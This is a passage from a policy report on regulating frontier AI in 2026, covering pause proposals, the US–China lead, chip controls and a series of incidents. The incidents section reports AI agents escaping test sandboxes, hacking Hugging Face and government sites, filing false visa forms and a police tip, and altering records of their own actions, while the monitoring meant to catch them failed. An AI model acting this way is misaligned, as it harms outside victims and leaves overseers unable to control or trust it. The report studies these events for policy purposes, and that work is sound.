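Officials could detect a large training run from a data centre's records or its use of chips, but would find it much harder to monitor how a company uses a model internally. Under Amodei's waiting period, an engineer couldn't use a new model to make its successor more capable, but could use it for safety research. Some work would serve both purposes, such as repairing a program that sorts training data for both the safety team and the team building the next model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic currently decides for itself whether such work counts as safety research or as making the successor more capable. A law could reduce the problem by barring the teams that build successors from using new models and requiring the company to record every use.

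Someone would still have to inspect those records. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says evaluators at the leading companies haven't received full employee access, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets. A statute could give inspectors that access and punish them for leaks.

To deter violations, a penalty has to exceed what a company could gain by breaking the rule. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day, or $900 million over a 90-day wait. That is about 1 percent of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed its shares in November. The Sanders–Casar bill has stronger penalties. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its charter and its technology. Recklessness would be easier to prove than the intent that computer-fraud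 law requires.

A temporary rule also needs a clear condition for ending. "Fully staffed" is a poor condition because it depends on presidential nominations, Senate confirmations and hiring. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it by filling them with people who would write weak rules. Amodei's waiting period has a better ending condition, since it would expire automatically unless the agency extended it. Congress could limit the number of extensions and require the agency to publish its reasons for them.

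Congress can regulate American companies wherever they train, but foreign developers are harder to cover. It can restrict the sale of their models in the United States, but it can't inspect a laboratory in China. The Sanders–Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar argues that American limits would slow Chinese developers too, because they train on American models. This would hold only as long as Chinese progress depends on copying those models.

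### Who would set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of technology executives, objects to letting the industry answer that question. He agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Amodei's company was winning it. His argument is strongest against an antitrust exemption, which could let companies privately agree on release dates that also suited their profits. Congress could avoid this by setting the waiting period itself.

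Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei's plan depends on a regulator whom nobody regulates, and that rules written for companies with large legal departments would shut out everyone else. The first objection is a good reason for court review and fixed deadlines. The second applies to some proposals more than others. If only models that advanced the frontier had to wait, a smaller company could keep working while the leader waited, and might catch up. A ban on passing a capability threshold could instead protect a company whose models had already passed it.

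A pause may also cause problems when it ends, because companies that spent a year buying chips and improving their methods without training a new model could then release one that is a much bigger jump than usual. Pausing data-centre construction at the same time would limit that jump, but it would also affect people who use the same data centres for weather forecasts or hospital records.

A pause could also delay medical cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a year's pause could lead to many deaths. Supporters of a pause reply that researchers could still use existing models. The Sanders–Casar bill would leave released models in use, but it would forbid anyone to fine-tune those above the threshold, even for medicine.

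### What the public supports

Several polls suggest that Americans want more control over AI, but news reports give the findings without the full questions. The table keeps as much of the reported wording as possible. Casar cited the second poll on the radio, Sanders cited the third and fourth in his December speech, and Crowell & Moring reported the exit poll.

| Poll | Reported finding |
|---|---|
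| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% think AI has been developing "too fast" |
| Data for Progress, a progressive think tank | About 70% support "an immediate ban on artificial superintelligence", and about 25% oppose it |
| Poll cited by Sanders | 81% believe Congress "is not doing enough to regulate AI" |
| Poll cited by Sanders | 70% oppose building AI data centres "in their communities" |
| Midterm exit poll | 56% call AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress |

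The AP-NORC result is the most direct evidence on speed, but a respondent who answers "too fast" might want anything from an annual audit to a permanent ban. The Data for Progress question is more specific, though the answers probably depend on how the pollster defined superintelligence. Sanders's figure on data centres is weak evidence about support for a national pause, because people often oppose a building near their home that they would accept elsewhere. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so its results don't distinguish voters who feared losing control of AI from those who were angry about their electricity bills.

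## Would federal rules cost the United States its lead over China?

Opponents of licensing and pacing most often object that China would overtake the United States. In May, Trump cited China as a reason for declining to sign the first draft of his testing order, and in October Jay Clayton warned about the risk of not being first. The objection depends on four claims: that the American lead is small enough to lose, that the rules would eliminate much of it, that China wouldn't slow down too, and that losing the lead would be worse than the dangers the rules would reduce. There is good evidence on the size of the lead, but much less on the other three claims.

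### How large is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index of ability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the strongest open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. That is a generous definition of catching up, and when Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

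The highest-scoring open models in Epoch AI's data came from Chinese companies, so the estimate is a fair guide to China's position. Epoch also compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Cyber tests give similar results. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding software flaws and breaking codes, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also ran it ten times against a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI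 treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. In 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Public tests may overstate the abilities of Chinese models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 4.8. On a private test that asks a model to rewrite software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The two tests measure different skills, so this is only weak evidence, but Epoch also says that open models tend to do worse on private tests. CAISI published this assessment in July, so the June instruction to stop publishing evidently didn't end its reports on Chinese models. In the spring, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind,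 while AISI found it only five months behind on its short cyber tasks.

The table also includes a cyber estimate from October, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Chinese or open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter definition |
| CAISI | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
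| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The best American models did much better in hacking tests than Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on July 16, though some people think the United States has already lost its lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building the part of a website that users see. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In 41 attempts to write an exploit, K3 never produced one that would let an attacker run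 any code they chose, while the best American models produced 20 on average.

Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, according to The Next Web (2026). That figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. On a standard rating scale of this kind, a 39-point difference means people prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. This is a narrow lead in popularity, and it doesn't measure how well the models perform on the hardest tasks.

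The American lead is small. Most estimates put it between four and eight months, which China could make up during a long American pause. It is less clear how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead first how big it should be. None had a clear answer, so they could keep calling for a bigger lead however large it became.

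### How much would the rules slow American developers?

The table compares the 30-day review in the June 2026 order with the time between releases. The dates come from Epoch, except those for Kimi K3, which come from the joint British and American test.

| Developer | Period | Average interval | Shortest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52 days | 28 days |
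| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 82 days | 70 days |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) to Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 84 days | 82 days |

A company can train its next model while testers examine the current one, so a 30-day review would delay each release by up to 30 days, and the delays wouldn't accumulate. The company could also do some of its own testing during those 30 days. If OpenAI instead had to finish each review before starting work on the next model, its average interval between releases would rise from 52 days to 82, and it would release four or five models a year instead of seven.

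At worst, a 30-day delay would use up a quarter of a four-month lead or a seventh of a seven-month one. A 90-day review, as in Senator Romney's bill, could use up three quarters of the shorter lead. These figures apply to what customers can buy. They overstate the effect on research, because the company could keep using the model internally to build its successor. Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict that internal use. Two 90-day waits could delay the company by about six months if other work stopped, which is close to the whole lead on many estimates.

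Paperwork is a smaller concern. The Commerce Department expected Biden's reporting rule to create little work for companies, but the rule never took effect, and yearly audits would cost more than reporting.

Chinese companies already compete for American customers mainly on price. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, describes a test in which several models built the same online coffee shop, which cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Fable 5. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from MiniMax, a Shanghai company. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost weren't a problem. An audit would add little to a price difference of that size, though a sudden ban on a model might drive customers away permanently.

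The closest thing to an experiment is Lutnick's export controls on Anthropic, which kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days in June. American models were still well ahead in the joint cyber tests in July. But one short interruption is weak evidence about the effect of a permanent rule, so the claim that reports, audits or 30-day reviews would end the United States' lead remains untested. The arithmetic does suggest that a one-year pause by the United States alone would end its lead if China kept its pace.

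### Would China keep going?

China already requires something close to a licence for public chatbots. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion.

Under a Chinese technical standard from 2024, a company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing its model. When it draws 1,000 of them at random, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample from a separate list of forbidden questions. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

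These rules mostly protect the Communist Party's control over information. They exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China and don't limit how capable a model may be. They also seem to do little about hacking. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions, but it never refused to develop exploits step by step as an agent.

Even so, Chinese companies have released strong models every few months despite required checks before release, so such checks don't have to ruin an industry. The comparison is limited because China's rules cover services for the Chinese public and may not delay the publication of a model's weights.

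In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The American side also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel could be useful if, for example, an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test and Beijing mistook the intrusion for a deliberate attack. But a dialogue doesn't oblige either country to train fewer models, and Trump had rejected international AI regulation at the United Nations the same week. El Financiero reported in October that neither government seemed willing to slow down.

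Chinese developers might still slow down without an agreement, because they learn so much from American models. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based only on its computing power. Distillation, which means training on the outputs of other models, reportedly closes about half of that gap when Chinese developers use American models. Anthropic says Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months.

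A rule that delayed American releases would also delay this copying. During a pause in training, by contrast, Chinese developers could keep copying existing models until they caught up, and would then have to advance on their own. Nobody knows how fast they would advance, because every model to lead Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. The evidence supports the claim that Beijing won't choose to slow down, but it doesn't support the assumption that China would keep its current pace without new American models to copy.

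### Would losing the lead be worse?

People who fear a Chinese lead worry that an authoritarian government would have the best tools for surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons. The tests give them some support. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Since Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, a Chinese lead might let anyone download the world's most capable model and remove its safeguards.

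An American lead also gives defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities from an open model. If the lag fell from six months to one month, a hospital would have far less time to fix its software.

But a six-month lead doesn't keep dangerous abilities out of Chinese models for long. Epoch reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

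A lead over China also does not protect anyone from accidents in the United States. The test agent in the earlier example would still have broken into the Ohio dental supplier's server if China had been five years behind. If the main danger is that developers lose control of a very capable system, building it first is a poor reason to skip precautions.

Some safety rules would help preserve the lead. A duty to guard a frontier model's weights is one example, because a thief who copied them for a Chinese laboratory could erase the lead overnight. Whether the safety benefits of other rules would justify losing some of the lead depends on how likely a disaster is and how much worse Chinese leadership would be. No benchmark can settle those questions, and people who agree on every figure in this debate could still disagree about them.

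### Chip controls as an alternative

Limiting chip sales to China is a more direct way to protect the US lead than forgoing federal rules. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. 80,000 Hours says American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

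Chinese companies get access to these chips by buying the versions that export rules allow, by smuggling, and mostly by renting time in foreign data centres. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data for rented Nvidia servers, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

The administration's record on chips is hard to reconcile with its warnings about delay. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A month later, the department stopped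 foreigners from using Fable 5.

David Sacks, who lobbied against the May draft of the testing order, has said that "every month counts" in the race with China. As Trump's AI adviser, he also pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, though his company would earn money from the sales. The licences also did less harm than they could have. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, Beijing told its companies to hold off buying them to protect its own chipmakers, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The licences are still good evidence of the administration's priorities, because it approved the sales before it knew that Beijing would discourage them.

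In November the government and Congress moved towards tighter limits. On November 16, Commerce issued its rule on renting chips abroad. A week later it added Megaspeed to the Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was facing allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Members of both parties tried to attach chip limits to the annual defence bill. One proposal that Lau and colleagues describe, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would indefinitely bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The House party leaders, Republican Mike Johnson and Democrat Hakeem Jeffries, backed the idea of including chip limits.

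It is hard to say how much time such controls gain the United States. Anthropic claims that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, but Anthropic competes with the companies that would lose access. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that controls have slowed China substantially despite poor enforcement, but that China can still produce a few excellent models because controls constrain the whole industry more than any single training run. Chan testified to a House committee on China that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power because of limited capital as well as export controls. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

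Congress can adopt both chip controls and safety rules, and the controls could help make up for time lost to the rules. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightened export controls and cracked down on distillation. If that widened a six-month lead to nine months, the extra three months would offset even a 90-day review.

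## Have voluntary safeguards worked? The incidents of 2026

The Trump administration says that AI companies can police themselves and that existing law can deal with the harm they fail to prevent. In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems or misused them, and these incidents test both claims. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, so it leaves out whatever they haven't found or disclosed.

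### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards it uses in public products to measure the models' full abilities, according to OpenAI (2026). The models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face between July 8 and July 13. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had never planned to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

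Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. It disclosed the attack publicly on July 16, after reporting it to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the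 FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In May one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On June 27, 11 days before the attack began, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents' activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

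OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all such tests the same day. By July 24 it had found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April. A contractor had built the tests, and the test machines had an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor the contractor knew about.

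Anthropic contacted the victims on July 27 and made a public disclosure on July 30. It had reached only two of the three by then, and neither had noticed anything.

In August Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January. Anthropic says it then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found nothing else as serious. The same contractor had built all four tests. If Anthropic had noticed the January break-in at the time, it could probably have prevented the other three.

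### Government websites and false forms

OpenAI's review after the July attack found that in June one of its agents had entered, without permission, a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reported that OpenAI told the Australian authorities on September 10 and said it had found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records.

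On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also misused American government websites. One had found login details exposed online and used them to get Census Bureau data. Others had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports that Transluce, an outside research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. Transluce also found suspicious activity on other agencies' sites but couldn't trace all of it to OpenAI.

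Two weeks later, it emerged that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 applications for American visas through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The forms were incomplete, so officials never processed them. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the August forms to 2025, but MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, dates all 20 to 2026. If 2026 is right, the agents filed the 19 August applications after Anthropic had announced its first three break-ins.

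Another Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder on July 18. The police website's spam filter caught it before detectives saw it.

| Incident | Who found it | When the victim and the government learned of it | Legal response by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 8–13 | Hugging Face; OpenAI identified its own agents on July 20 | Hugging Face told law enforcement by July 16; OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21 | Lawsuits by California and a private plaintiff; state, Senate and FTC inquiries |
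| Claude break-ins, earliest in January | Anthropic, in July and August | Anthropic contacted the first three victims on July 27; it gives no date for telling the government | The FTC inquiry covers Anthropic |
| Medicare portal, June | OpenAI | September 10, between 72 and 101 days later | California cites Australian government sites in its lawsuit |
| US government websites, summer | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI told agencies in the weeks before September 25 | No separate case announced |
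| Visa forms, May and August | Anthropic, in late September | About October 8, more than four months after the first form | The White House demanded notice and repairs but named no penalty |
| Police tip, July 18 | Anthropic, on September 28 | October 7, 81 days later | The same White House demand |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* also lists Google among the developers with agent incidents. It gives no date, victim or notice period for a case involving Google's Gemini models, so we can't tell from that case whether voluntary notice worked.

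### Evidence for self-policing

Anthropic's search is the best evidence that voluntary safeguards can work. At least two victims learned of a break-in only because Anthropic searched for it. The company published the results even though this somewhat damaged its reputation, and existing reporting laws might not have required it to do so. Anthropic also encouraged other developers to check their records, and Meta later disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

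OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the July attack and gave them about 1,300 records of what its agents had done and why. It limited the study to the events of July 7 to 13, but still went further than most companies do after a security failure. The two groups published a 91-page report.

Both companies also stopped some work without a legal order. Anthropic temporarily halted its hacking tests and some training, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). OpenAI shut down the research model, accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls, and delayed the release of its Astra model. In August it announced a two-week pause in training aimed at deployment. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models.

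The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is stronger evidence that voluntary safeguards can work than a pause after an attack, because OpenAI gave up a product launch over a problem it had found before customers did.

These decisions show that companies will sometimes put safety ahead of speed, but each company chose when to stop and could choose when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had better safeguards, a condition that outsiders can't easily check.

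### Late notice and repeated failures

The clearest evidence against self-policing is that Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the July attack. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks, and the company's own rules allowed them to continue.

The companies were then slow to disclose many other incidents. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed some of them as quickly as it would have liked, and said it was prioritising the most serious. That is sensible for a large review, but less helpful to an agency that could be checking its own systems while it waits.

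California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly reported 27 cases by the time the state sued in November, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If those figures are right, the public knew about roughly a third of the cases at most. The cases were not necessarily successful attacks, and OpenAI may have judged many of them too minor to publish, but nobody outside the company could check that judgement.

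Failures continued after the companies promised improvements. On September 20, according to the same complaint, another OpenAI agent got out of its test environment during a training run. OpenAI detected it within minutes, much faster than in July, but the run continued another two hours before a person intervened.

The visa forms submitted by Anthropic's AI agent point to a different weakness. After July, the company cut off live internet access in its hacking tests, the kind that had caused the first scandal, and in some other risky tests. Agents in its remaining internal tests could still reach real websites until October, when Anthropic extended the restriction to them, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*.

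The companies' early explanations were also unreliable. OpenAI first said its agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. In July Anthropic suggested that its models had believed they were in a simulation. It later corrected this, concluding that the models had tended to disregard evidence to the contrary, and said it shouldn't have relied so heavily on their own explanations. Officials who had based rules on either account in July would have misunderstood the problem.

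### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

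The change reflects the competitive pressure that a pacing law is meant to relieve. It also shows how little a voluntary promise binds a company, since Anthropic could withdraw its promise when competition made it hard to keep.

The pledge probably wouldn't have prevented the break-ins, because a promise to pause is useful only if the company knows that something has gone wrong. The January attack happened while the pledge was in force, but Anthropic didn't discover the attack until August. In July, when the pledge was no longer in force, Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found signs of trouble.

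Anthropic has also changed its danger threshold for novel weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reports that its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may test for the worst danger more precisely, but a company that writes its own threshold can also raise it as its models get close. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but hasn't done so.

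### What the law did afterwards

Officials responded to the Hugging Face attack within weeks. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (MLex, 2026, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*), and Alabama issued a subpoena later in August. On September 9, members of a Senate subcommittee sent Altman questions (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). A private lawsuit seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, but OpenAI calls the case "without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

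A criminal case looks difficult because computer-fraud law requires intent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a civil suit against OpenAI on November 16, 118 days after the company admitted responsibility. He claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance and that the company misled people about its safety, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The case doesn't depend on malice. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

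California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If a judge found that each of the two named defendants committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A judge could count many more violations, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

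The lawsuit could also discourage the openness that self-policing depends on. OpenAI told investigators that there had been more than 80 incidents, and Bonta used that figure against the company. He also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Other companies may decide to look less hard for incidents or write less down. A legal duty to keep records and report incidents would give them less freedom to do so.

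### Which rules would have helped?

The table compares the incidents with the main policy options. The answers are judgements about what each rule could plausibly have done.

| Rule | Hugging Face | Claude break-ins | Medicare and US government sites | Visa forms and police tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to release | No effect: OpenAI never planned to release the main model | No effect: the agents acted during tests | Little effect: OpenAI's review concerned training and testing | Little effect: the agents acted during tests |
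| Licence to develop | Might have prevented it if OpenAI had to stop after an alarm | Probably prevented them if inspectors had checked internet access | Might have prevented some by limiting agents' internet use | Might have prevented them in the same way |
| Pre-release test | No: the attack happened during a test | No: Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning | Unlikely: a test would have to copy ordinary web research | Unlikely: few tests look for false forms |
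| Audit | Might have shortened it by exposing weak monitoring | Probably prevented them if the auditor had inspected the contractor's tests | Might have found them sooner in the agents' records | Might have found them sooner in the same way |
| Duty to report | Little after July 20; more if the June alarm had counted | Little: Anthropic told victims three days after finding the cases | Faster notice if OpenAI had known for weeks | Police could have heard six days earlier under a 72-hour rule |
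| Existing law | May punish OpenAI: California's case is pending | Hard to punish without proof of intent or negligence | Hard to punish where agents took only public data | Hard to punish: little measurable loss |

Most of the known incidents happened while companies were training or testing models, before any release that a regulator could block. A law requiring approval before release would have left OpenAI free to run the research model that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's October review also found problems in employees' own use of AI, according to TGCOM24's *Anthropic*, and such a law would have missed those too. The FRONTIER Act would go further, because some of its duties cover internal use.

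More testing would not have solved the problem either, since testing gave many of these agents the opportunity. The AI Incident Database also lists a case in which Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents reportedly took unapproved actions on the live internet during tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Any law that requires dangerous tests should therefore set security standards for whoever runs them, including government testers.

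Audits look more promising, especially for catching simple faults. An auditor who asked Anthropic's contractor to prove that its test network was offline might have found the open connection in an afternoon. An auditor at OpenAI would have been much less likely to find the unknown software flaw that its agents used, but could have asked why it had no rule requiring staff to stop a test after an alarm like the one in June.

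A reporting deadline would have helped less than the long delays suggest. The call to the police came 81 days after the false murder tip, but Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery could have removed only six of the remaining nine days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 72 days before discovery.

State reporting laws also have large gaps. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois and concluded that these laws arguably didn't cover the Hugging Face attack. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR later found that agents had altered records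 of their own actions, which makes deception easier to argue, but the greater risk of catastrophe would still be hard to show.

They propose that companies report surprising behaviour and safety failures even if nobody has been hurt, including in models the public can't use. A company could send a short notice of a serious incident immediately and the details later, and report less serious incidents periodically. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to tell the government about the June 27 alarm before its agents attacked anyone.
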